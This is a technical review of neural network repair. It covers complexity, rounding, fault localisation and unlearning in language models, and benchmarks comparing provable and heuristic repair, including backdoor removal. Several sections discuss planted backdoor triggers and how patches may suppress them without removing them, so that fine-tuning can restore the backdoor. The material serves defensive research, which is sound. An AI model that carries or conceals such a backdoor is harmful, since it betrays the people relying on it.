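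When weights can take any real value, the repair problem belongs to a different class, ∃∀ℝ. Verification multiplies unknown activations by known weights, so the constraints are linear within a region. In repair the weights are unknown too, so the constraints contain products of unknowns. PRDNN and APRNN avoid these products by changing one layer at a time. ProRepair uses gradient descent, which can handle them but may not find a solution.

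These results concern worst-case networks. Real cases can be much easier, as ProRepair's runtime of a few seconds on ACAS Xu shows. But the results make it unlikely that a better algorithm will remove the difficulty for all networks.

### Proofs for real numbers and rounded weights

Repair methods usually treat weights as real numbers, but a computer stores them with limited precision. Rounding can undo a repair that was proved correct, especially one that changes the weights as little as possible, because such a repair often satisfies the property with almost no margin.

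A weight of −1.971 is enough to put every input on the segment in class 0, with a lead of about 0.004 at x₀ = 1.1. Rounding the weight to −1.97 makes class 0 trail by 0.006 at that point, and the inputs from 1.1 to about 1.1005 fail. These inputs make up 0.06% of the segment, so 1,000 random tests would miss them more than half the time.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* therefore says that rounding changes the problem, and recommends that repair tools state which version they solve. The simplest safeguard is to round the weights first and then verify the rounded network. Another is to require a margin, such as a lead of at least 0.05, but the operator still has to show that rounding cannot eliminate it. Proving the property for every combination of weights within the rounding error is harder than ordinary verification. For ReLU networks, the paper shows that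 this problem is complete for ∀ℝ, a class that again involves products of unknowns.

Even a proof for the rounded weights may not hold for the deployed network if the verifier treats the calculations as exact. The deployed network also rounds its sums and products, and the result can depend on the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. The paper cites work by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, who studied verification with this finite-precision arithmetic and found it PSPACE-complete for one type of specification, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in the polynomial hierarchy. The controllers that ReachECO repairs avoid these rounding errors because they are Boolean circuits. The patch changes stored whole numbers, so the repaired controller computes exactly the actions that the proof assumes.

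## Does localisation find the parameters that need changing?

A verifier can reject a bad patch, but someone still has to choose which weights to change. Arachne, NNrepair, CARE and SHARPEN all rank neurons or weights first, whereas PRDNN, APRNN and ProRepair change whole layers without such a ranking. Supporters of localisation make three different claims, often without separating them:

- Influence: the located neurons or weights affect the error.
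- Sufficiency: changing them can correct the error.
- Advantage: changing them works better than changing others.

Only the advantage claim justifies the effort of localising, because if any set of weights of the same size would work as well, the operator could pick one at random. Even if all three claims are true, the repaired network may not have the property, because that also depends on the new values given to the weights.

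The two-input network from NNrepair's example illustrates the difference. It has to put every input with x₁ = 2 and x₀ between 1.1 and 1.9 in class 0, and neuron N₂ contributes to every failure. NNrepair selects the weight from N₁ to N₂ over the weight from N₀ to N₂. Changing the selected weight from −1.5 to −1.98 repairs the whole segment, so influence and sufficiency both hold. But lowering the other weight from 2 to 1.58 also repairs the whole segment, and the five inputs used in the original repair stay correct. The smallest changes that work are:

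| Requirement | Weight from N₁ (selected) | Weight from N₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Switch N₂ off at the failing input (1.5, 2) | 0.318 | 0.350 |
| Class 0 on the whole segment | 0.471 | 0.414 |

Correcting the classification of the input that NNrepair used requires a smaller change to the selected weight than to the other weight, but correcting it across the region requires a larger one. Finding the right location is also not enough, since setting the selected weight to −1.9 leaves 7% of the segment in the wrong class.

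### Comparisons with random and rival selections

In the 2019 tests of Arachne, random selection corrected nothing, but the comparison was uneven. Sohn and colleagues gave the random and gradient-only baselines one weight per failing image, and each run had only one such image, while the full method could change every weight on its Pareto front. A weight into the output layer affects the score of only one label. If the network labels a cat as a dog, only weights into "cat" or "dog" can correct the error. Four out of five random choices therefore had no chance of working with ten labels, and over 95% had no chance with 43 traffic-sign labels.

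Random selection might well have done worse even with an equal number of weights, but these results do not show by how much. Gradient selection, with only one weight, still corrected the failing image more than half as often as the full method on traffic signs and CIFAR-10. In the journal version's test, it corrected more errors than the full method but also made many more correct answers wrong.

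The comparison of CARE's choice with gradient and random selection in *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* was fairer, because each method selected equally many neurons. It also included a search over all the weights, which got only as much time as CARE's. These are the averages from the paper's table of results:

| Selection | Backdoor success removed | ACAS Xu violations removed | Unfairness removed | Accuracy lost in fairness tasks (points) |
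|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 99.5% | 99.8% | 61.9% | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 27.4% | 35.7% | 73.6% | 17.8 |
| Random | 6.4% | 24.4% | 73.7% | 11.8 |
| All weights | 36.2% | 74.2% | 67.8% | 20.1 |

For backdoors and ACAS Xu, this is good evidence for CARE's claimed advantage. In four of the six fairness tasks, repairing randomly chosen neurons reduced unfairness more than repairing the ones CARE chose, so for fairness CARE's only advantage is in preserving accuracy.

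The table also shows that a poor localiser can be worse than none. On ACAS Xu, changing all the weights removed about twice as many violations as changing the gradient-selected neurons. On one of the three networks, the two methods removed 57% and 0.04% of violations respectively.

SHARPEN's tests support the same conclusion. Repairing its top-ranked neurons almost eliminated a backdoor, while repairing random neurons barely affected it. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* reports a similar gap for adversarial attacks on the same type of network. Repairing the top-ranked neurons reduced the attack success rate by 95.00%, compared with 0.48% for random neurons and 0.66% for the lowest-ranked ones. For racial bias, repairing even the lowest-ranked neurons produced a 16.67% reduction.

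The paper describes the random baseline only by its number of neurons, so part of the gap may come from choosing better layers rather than better neurons within them. The backdoor localiser also used a clean copy of the network for comparison. The paper argues that its choice of neurons suits other search algorithms, but tested this only on fairness, where the choice of neurons mattered least.

*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* tests only the influence claim. Its method identifies neurons that are active more often on failing inputs than on passing ones and links them into paths through the layers. It then alters correctly classified images to activate these paths and counts how many the network misclassifies. The best version reached a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault, which ranks neurons individually.

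The study compared localisers by the errors they could provoke, but did not repair anything. The higher rate seems to come mainly from how the study altered the images rather than from the paths, because the same kind of paths with a simpler way of altering the images gave a rate of only 60.61%, well below DeepFault's. The methods also had different limits on how far they could change an image, which makes the rates harder to compare.

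### Language models: where a fact is stored and where to edit it

The most direct tests of the claim that localisation gives an advantage use language models. Editing a model means replacing a fact it has learned, and unlearning means removing one.

Doubts about localisation go back to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), where Hase, Bansal and colleagues point out that many papers test a localisation by editing the suggested place and seeing whether the behaviour changes. This test does not show whether an edit elsewhere would have worked as well. The same objection applies to repair papers that treat a successful patch as evidence for their localiser.

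Hase and colleagues examined Causal Tracing, a method that locates facts such as "The Space Needle is in the city of Seattle". It adds noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", which in this example lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. It then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

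If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.462, for example, their tracing effect would be 0.5.

Hase and colleagues took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and replaced each with a false one using ROME, a method that edits the weights of one layer. They repeated this at nine layers. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked best where the tracing effect was large. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

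ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the tracing effect had little variation to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. But if an edit works almost anywhere, that is also evidence against the advantage claim. Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other localisation methods, editing methods, models and data sets.

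They also tried four variants of the editing task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing results were most closely related to editing success when the edit had to restore the correct answer from a noised prompt, which is almost exactly what Causal Tracing measures. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

Controlled experiments in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) did not support the assumption behind localised unlearning that finding and changing specific parameters effectively removes unwanted knowledge.

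In an ordinary model, however, nobody knows where a fact is stored, and checking one localiser against another measures only whether they agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore chose the location themselves. They trained language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Each group's data could change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Unlearning methods then had to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

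Boglioni and colleagues measured how precisely each method targeted the right weights. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the groups to be forgotten shows stronger signs of targeted change than a randomly chosen other weight. A method that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, while an "oracle" method given the true locations scored 0.915. Yet SimNPO's outputs showed almost as much forgetting as the oracle's, so a test of outputs alone would hardly have distinguished them.

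In a further attack, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other personal data and counted how many of 100 "forgotten" people's email addresses reappeared. The oracle leaked the fewest, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex, two methods that localise before they edit, leaked many. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did.

The experiment suggests that a correct location can make a change more durable, and that current methods do not find it. But no method in the comparison applies the oracle's simple training objective to a random set of weights of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the location. Boglioni and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in such a confined way.

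The kind of component a localiser selects may also matter. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) studied localisation based on the mechanisms a model uses to recall facts. Methods such as Causal Tracing select components with a large effect on the output, but these components may only extract an answer that earlier layers have already looked up. *Mechanistic Unlearning* argues that if an edit blocks only the extraction, an attacker may find another way to extract the answer. According to the workshop version, *Robust Knowledge Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations*, unlearning confined to the recall mechanisms was harder to reverse and had fewer side effects than unlearning without localisation.

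*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identified parameter vectors that encode particular concepts and reached a compatible result. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model was running, but deleting the vectors removed the knowledge of those concepts.

The network also limits what localisation can achieve. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied the model while keeping the data and algorithms fixed. Models with less entangled representations balanced forgetting and retaining better under all three algorithms tested. In a heavily entangled network, even a perfect localiser may find no set of weights that an operator can change without side effects.

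These results concern replacing facts rather than repairing classifiers, so they do not refute the results of CARE or SHARPEN. They do suggest an extra test for backdoor repair, which is to fine-tune the repaired model on clean data and measure the attack success rate again. A patch might suppress the response to the trigger without removing its source, and further training could then bring the backdoor back.

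### Is the neuron the right unit?

CARE and SHARPEN rank neurons, Arachne ranks individual weights, and the path study ranks chains of neurons. Editing a whole neuron is risky if it has several unrelated functions, as interpretability researchers have generally thought many neurons do. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so weakening it to correct an error about cats could cause new errors about cars.

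Neurons that mix several functions may be less common than this view implies. If most neurons have one main function, editing a neuron should disturb unrelated behaviour less, and engineers could work out what a suspect neuron does before changing it. The sign of the activation would still matter for repair, because a neuron could have one function when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, and changing its incoming weights could affect both. ReLU neurons avoid this problem because their output is never negative.

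Even if each neuron has one function, each function may involve many neurons, and a fault could be spread over hundreds of them. The neurons may also be working correctly while a later layer combines their signals badly. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier has one neuron for red and another for octagons, but gives the octagon neuron too little weight when it scores "stop sign". The octagon neuron is involved in the error, but the weight that needs changing is in the next layer.

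LACUNA gives another reason for doubt. Its six groups were made up of individual weights scattered at random, so a neuron with 2,000 eligible incoming weights would have about 100 in each group. Selecting whole neurons could not have separated the groups, yet the models still learned many of the details. Although this storage was artificial, it shows that a network can learn information in a pattern that does not follow the boundaries between neurons.

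### Does a smaller search justify localisation?

A more modest argument for localisation is that searching over all the weights is impractical. CMA-ES, the search algorithm in SHARPEN, tracks how pairs of weights vary together. For n weights this takes n(n + 1)/2 numbers, or 5,050 for 100 weights and about 85 million for the roughly 13,000 parameters of an ACAS Xu network. CARE's comparison supports the argument, since searching over all the weights reduced the backdoors' success much less than CARE did in the same time.

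But a random selection makes the search equally small. In CARE's backdoor tests, selecting random neurons did much worse than using all the weights, at 6.4% against 36.2%. A smaller search helps only if changing the selected weights can produce a good repair, so this defence still depends on the advantage claim.

Localisation also doesn't always make repair faster. SHARPEN's score was highest with 20 selected neurons and fell when it selected more, but the running time hardly changed, because most of it went into running the network on the repair inputs. The case for localisation is weaker still for methods that can handle many weights at once, such as gradient descent. In the comparison by You and colleagues, the whole-model methods used gradient descent and corrected more errors than the other methods.

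An experiment to settle the question would have to vary only the choice of weights. Researchers would run the same search, with the same failing inputs and budget, on the weights the localiser selects, on all the weights, and on many random selections. Each random selection should contain as many weights from each layer as the localiser's. A localiser no better than chance would beat every one of 19 random selections only one time in 20. Researchers should count corrected failures and new errors on unseen inputs, and use a verifier to check whether the property holds.

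For a finite list of inputs, linear programming allows a more direct test. Researchers could restrict PRDNN to one neuron's weights at a time and calculate the smallest change that corrects the output for every listed input, or prove that no change to those weights can. Repeating this for every neuron would rank the neurons without relying on a localiser. The ranking would be exact only for PRDNN's decoupled network, in which the on/off states stay fixed, but it would show whether the neurons that CARE or SHARPEN selects are easier to repair than the ones they leave out.

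## What a guarantee costs and what it covers

Supporters of heuristic repair mainly object that provable repair scales poorly; they rarely claim that tests are as good as proofs. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* argues that methods with theoretical guarantees often struggle with larger networks. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs*, add that provable repair must succeed on every listed input, so it becomes infeasible when the list exceeds a few hundred. A heuristic search can instead aim to satisfy as many as possible. Supporters of provable repair reply that a heuristic method may not even correct the inputs it was given. Point-wise repair allows the best comparison, because both kinds of method can attempt it.

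### Fifty images and five methods

Ma and colleagues, who developed ProRepair, ran the largest direct comparison. They planted backdoors in two families of image classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG, using four data sets and three triggers: a white square, a watermark, and a random pattern blended into the whole image. In each of the 24 settings, the repair had to restore the correct label on 50 images with the trigger. Two of the five methods, I-REPAIR and SEAM, were heuristic. SEAM makes the network unlearn the backdoor and then retrains it on clean images. The two heuristic methods also received clean images amounting to 1% of the training data.

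The table averages the published results over the settings in which each method finished. Before repair, the networks classified about 6% of the triggered images correctly.

| Method | Specified images corrected | Accuracy lost, ResNet18 (points) | Accuracy lost, VGG (points) | Unseen triggered images correct | Time per repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRepair | 100% | 2.1 | 1.6 | 73% | 1.2 to 2.3 seconds |
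| PRDNN | 100% | 14.3 | 63.2 | 18% | 15 minutes to 6.4 hours |
| APRNN | 100% | 12.2 | 62.8 | 16% | 2 to 29 minutes |
| SEAM | 76% | 38.3 | 27.2 | 35% | 0.4 to 6.7 seconds |
| I-REPAIR | 35% | 6.1 | 7.9 | 20% | 1.2 to 25 seconds |

SEAM never corrected all 50 images. I-REPAIR corrected all 50 in only one setting and none in five others. Its success depended heavily on the trigger. On average it corrected 59% of the specified images with the white square, 35% with the watermark and about 10% with the blended pattern. Giving it more failing images, or up to 5% of the training data, did not help against the blended pattern. In a separate test on networks with tanh activation, I-REPAIR corrected every specified image on both data sets.

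PRDNN and APRNN corrected all 50 whenever they finished. PRDNN needed more than 256 GB of memory in three settings, and APRNN's linear program had no solution in two. Their repairs could also make the network unusable. On a traffic-sign classifier with the blended trigger, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 8.42% with PRDNN and 5.42% with APRNN, although both repaired networks met their specification. In 36 of the 43 completed repairs, the network still misclassified more than three quarters of the unseen triggered images.

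Four further tests used harder attacks. In one, PRDNN met the specification for only 98% of the images, though a provable method should meet it for all of them. Rounding error is a possible cause.

### Is it the proof that costs accuracy?

For a finite list of inputs, anyone can check the property by running the network once on each input. I-REPAIR's one complete success is therefore as certain as any of ProRepair's. An operator could turn I-REPAIR into a provable point-wise method by discarding every network that fails this check, although in these tests that would have left only one network out of 24. The check takes almost no time and doesn't affect accuracy, since it changes no weights. PRDNN and APRNN lose accuracy because of how they search for new weights.

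The set-up probably made these losses worse. The specification listed only failing images, so only the preference for small changes protected the correct answers. To save memory, Ma and colleagues also let both methods change only some rows of one layer's weight table, and a repair confined to fewer weights may have to change each of them more. They attribute the losses to changing late layers, which ProRepair does not change. But on the CIFAR-10 version of ResNet18 with the white square, the late-layer methods lost about one point of accuracy, while ProRepair lost three.

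ProRepair's guarantee does not cover its good results on unseen images either. Those results depend partly on aiming for the middle of a box of good features. When Ma and colleagues aimed instead for a single good point found by gradient descent, accuracy stayed high but the repair generalised less well. Enlarging a small box improved generalisation, but only up to a certain size.

The same paper tests repair of images corrupted by fog, blur, noise and similar effects. Each repair had to correct 100 images of one of 15 types. These are the averages for a digit classifier with six layers of 100 neurons:

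| Method | Accuracy on clean images | Unseen corrupted images correct | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 96.29% | 75.26% | |
| ProRepair | 95.60% | 88.08% | 1.6 |
| PRDNN | 93.76% | 76.71% | 5.1 |
| APRNN | 93.44% | 80.25% | 99.8 |
| REASSURE | 96.29% | 75.39% | 1,921.1 |

REASSURE lost no accuracy because each of its patches acts only in and around one linear region. For the same reason, its corrections hardly generalised to similar errors elsewhere. On foggy digits, it corrected every image specified for repair, but the share of unseen foggy images that the network classified correctly stayed at 23.20%. ProRepair raised that share to 81.93%.

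APRNN's changes spread further, and for eight of the 15 types, the repaired network did worse on unseen images of that type than the original had. On unseen rotated digits, for instance, accuracy fell from 81.41% to 77.77%, although the network now classified all 100 specified images correctly. The test included no heuristic methods, so it shows only how much provable methods differ from one another.

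### When developers of heuristic methods run the tests

The SHARPEN paper also tested APRNN. APRNN had its worst result when repairing adversarial examples on a ResNet18 traffic-sign classifier, where it reduced the attack success rate by 96.70% and accuracy by 33.98%. On VGG13, the same kind of repair reduced attack success by 68.60% and accuracy by only 0.57%.

APRNN did surprisingly well against backdoors. Its average score on VGG13 and VGG16 was the second best of seven methods, behind SHARPEN. It took 650 seconds on average, compared with 80 for SHARPEN and 13,655 for CARE. It came fifth on ResNet18.

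These results reverse the pattern that Ma and colleagues found, in which APRNN did far more damage to VGG networks than to ResNet18. The contrast is sharpest for CIFAR-10 networks with a blended trigger. In Ma and colleagues' tests, APRNN reduced the accuracy of VGG11 from 91.5% to 42.57%. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* reports that APRNN reduced the accuracy of VGG13, a slightly deeper network of the same family, by 1.66%. I-REPAIR corrected none of the 50 specified images on VGG11 in the first set of tests, but in the second it cut the attack success rate on VGG13 by 96.06% and reduced accuracy by 27.70%.

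Different measures explain part of the disagreement. SHARPEN's developers count how often a triggered image receives the attacker's label, while ProRepair's developers require the correct label, so an image that gets some third label counts as a success only by SHARPEN's measure. The amount of data also differed. SHARPEN's backdoor study set aside 1,000 images for repair.

Neither difference explains why one network lost half its accuracy after repair with APRNN and the other lost almost none. The choice of layer and the limits on the weight changes are more likely causes. Ma and colleagues let each weight change by up to 10 in this task and picked the best layer they could find. The SHARPEN paper does not give APRNN's settings. It also does not report on how many of the specified inputs each repaired network met the specification, so its comparison omits the one result APRNN guarantees.

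CARE's lead over PRDNN was much smaller on three ACAS Xu networks, where CARE removed 99.6% of sampled violations and PRDNN removed 97.4%. *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* also reports that PRDNN disturbed less of the networks' other behaviour (0.01% against CARE's 0.15%). These figures don't entirely match other results in the paper, which give CARE an average of 99.8% with no measurable disturbance. CARE's developers generated the validation set with their own tool, and they had to correct a bug in their adaptation of PRDNN that affected two of the three networks. Under these conditions, a lead of about two points is weak evidence that CARE removes more violations.

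The comparison also measures something that PRDNN does not promise. Sotoudeh and Thakur define a region-wise specification as a finite set X of bounded polytopes, with a table of coefficients Aᴾ and a list of limits bᴾ for each polytope P. The repaired network N has to satisfy

Aᴾ N(x) ≤ bᴾ for every P in X and every x in P

The condition covers only inputs inside these polytopes. Random samples from a five-dimensional input set will almost never fall on a finite list of points or on flat slices, so PRDNN's 97.4% measures generalisation. CARE's search, by contrast, directly minimises the violation rate on a random sample.

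A proved repair can score worse on such a measure, as the segment from the NNrepair example shows. Every input in that segment should be in class 0. Suppose a provable method has to correct only the input at x₀ = 1.5 and keeps changes small. It can move the weight from −1.5 to −1.51. The result is certain for that input, but 49% of the segment still fails. A heuristic search that samples the whole segment might stop at −1.96, where about 1% fails. Its repair would do much better on random tests, although the search would not have proved the property for the segment. The provable method would remove all the failures if its specification covered the whole segment.

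Ishimoto and colleagues compared RepTran, their heuristic method for vision transformers, with three versions of PRoViT, the provable method by Nawas, Tao and Thakur. All four changed the same part of the network. The comparison measured errors corrected, correct answers broken and time taken. No version of PRoViT beat RepTran on all three measures, but that is a demanding standard, and RepTran did not meet it either, since some versions of PRoViT corrected more errors. RepTran ran 51% to 90% faster than the versions based on linear programming, one of which ran out of time on five of nine tests with one data set. The fine-tuning version was faster than RepTran but overfitted the repair set, which held at most 56 images.

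In all of these comparisons, the developers of one method ran the tests, and their own method did better. An independent benchmark would help. The SHARPEN paper mentions AIRepair, a platform for evaluating repair methods on common terms, but someone would have to use it to run both kinds of method on the same specifications to settle the dispute. A study by You and colleagues tested 16 methods under the same set-up, but judged them by accuracy, robustness, fairness and similar measures. A useful benchmark would also record which properties each repaired network provably satisfies, and let developers choose the settings for their own methods in advance.

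### What lies outside the proof

Correcting 50 triggered images does not prove that a backdoor is gone. ProRepair's weakest result was on a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-100 with the blended trigger. It corrected all 50 specified images, but the repaired network classified only 29.46% of the other triggered images correctly. The network classified 69.04% of ordinary images correctly, so the trigger still had a large effect. Some of the errors on triggered images may have been labels other than the attacker's, but the test did not count these separately.

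Adding more images to the list, up to 100, helped PRDNN and APRNN generalise better, but they also ran out of memory or found no solution more often. Ma and colleagues suggest that a backdoor may involve far more activation patterns than any realistic list of failing images can cover.

*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026), which studies the removal of skills from trained models, proves that no finite deterministic test of a model's outputs can certify that a skill is gone. A model can behave as required on every input in a fixed test list and still keep the skill for some other input. The paper constructs and runs an example. The same limit applies to a test set of 50 repaired images. Certifying removal requires an argument about the model's internals that covers all the inputs in question.

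Proofs over regions also leave gaps. In most of the region-wise image experiments by Ma and colleagues, each box let a chosen number of non-zero pixels vary and held the rest fixed. This follows the set-up used for APRNN and makes it easy to control the number of dimensions. But a real attacker could change any pixel, and a network that is provably robust on such a box may fail when one pixel outside the chosen set changes slightly.

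The specification can also be wrong. If an operator lists the wrong label for an image, provable repair will enforce the mistake, whereas a heuristic method that balances many goals may ignore it. More often, the specification captures only part of what people want. For example, the ACAS Xu network that always advises "clear of conflict" satisfies the stricter Property 2 but would let aircraft collide. The proof is correct in such a case, but someone still has to decide which other properties the network needs and test behaviour the specification doesn't cover.

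*FORGE* (2026) repairs language models that produce toxic text, and its guarantee depends heavily on the specification. The guarantee covers the prompts in the repair set, as judged by a toxicity scorer and a threshold. If the scorer misses a veiled insult, a sentence containing it can pass. The guarantee also holds only when the model always picks its most probable next token. Many applications pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different sentence.

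### How large a network can be

Both heuristic and provable methods have repaired large networks. CARE's largest test network had 107,595 neurons. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen repaired image classifiers with up to 22 million parameters without a proof. APRNN had already made provable repairs to classifiers with 60 million and 144 million parameters, though only for 50 photographs at a time. When the specification is a set of individual inputs, the number of inputs limits provable repair more than the size of the network does.

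Heuristic repair has an advantage when there are many requirements to satisfy. DefEnSyn, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen's method, adds a short program just before the network's last layer that overwrites a few features with combinations of others. It learns from 750 images, each in an ordinary and an attacked version, so it tries to satisfy 1,500 requirements at once. On a network with 22 million parameters, accuracy under one strong attack rose from 7.69% to 77.38%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.2 percentage points.

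That improvement was measured against only one attacker. DefEnSyn creates 30 programs and picks one at random for each input. When the network used a single program, accuracy under attack did not improve, because the attacker could query the network repeatedly and adapt. Much of the protection thus comes from the attacker not knowing which program the network will use. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen state that the method does not guarantee robustness.

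By 2026, researchers had extended provable repair to language models. *WARP* (2026) offers guaranteed repair for the inner layers of transformers that process text. It says that repair beyond the final layer had been an open challenge, and it classes the fact-editing method ROME as heuristic. *FORGE* goes further in one respect, by repairing models that generate text.

One of FORGE's two editing methods stays manageable by changing only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. If h is the state at some position and w_safe and w_toxic are the weights for two tokens, the requirement is

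w_safe · h − w_toxic · h ≥ m

where m is the chosen margin. The state h comes from earlier layers, which the repair does not touch, so the condition is linear in the weights however many layers the model has. A solver can therefore guarantee the margin at each listed position, and it can protect the top-ranked token at other positions in the same way. But a different token changes the text that follows, and with it the later states. FORGE therefore also generates the whole sentence again and accepts an edit only if the result passes the toxicity check.

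A proof that covers every input is much harder to extend to such models. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* proves that an edit removes one skill and preserves others, for all token sequences and for small changes to the numbers that represent each token. Its exact solver works only on piecewise-linear models, up to a simplified transformer with on-off gates. For a standard transformer, the paper uses bound propagation, which handles about nine times as many varying dimensions as the exact solver and gave the same answer wherever both could run.
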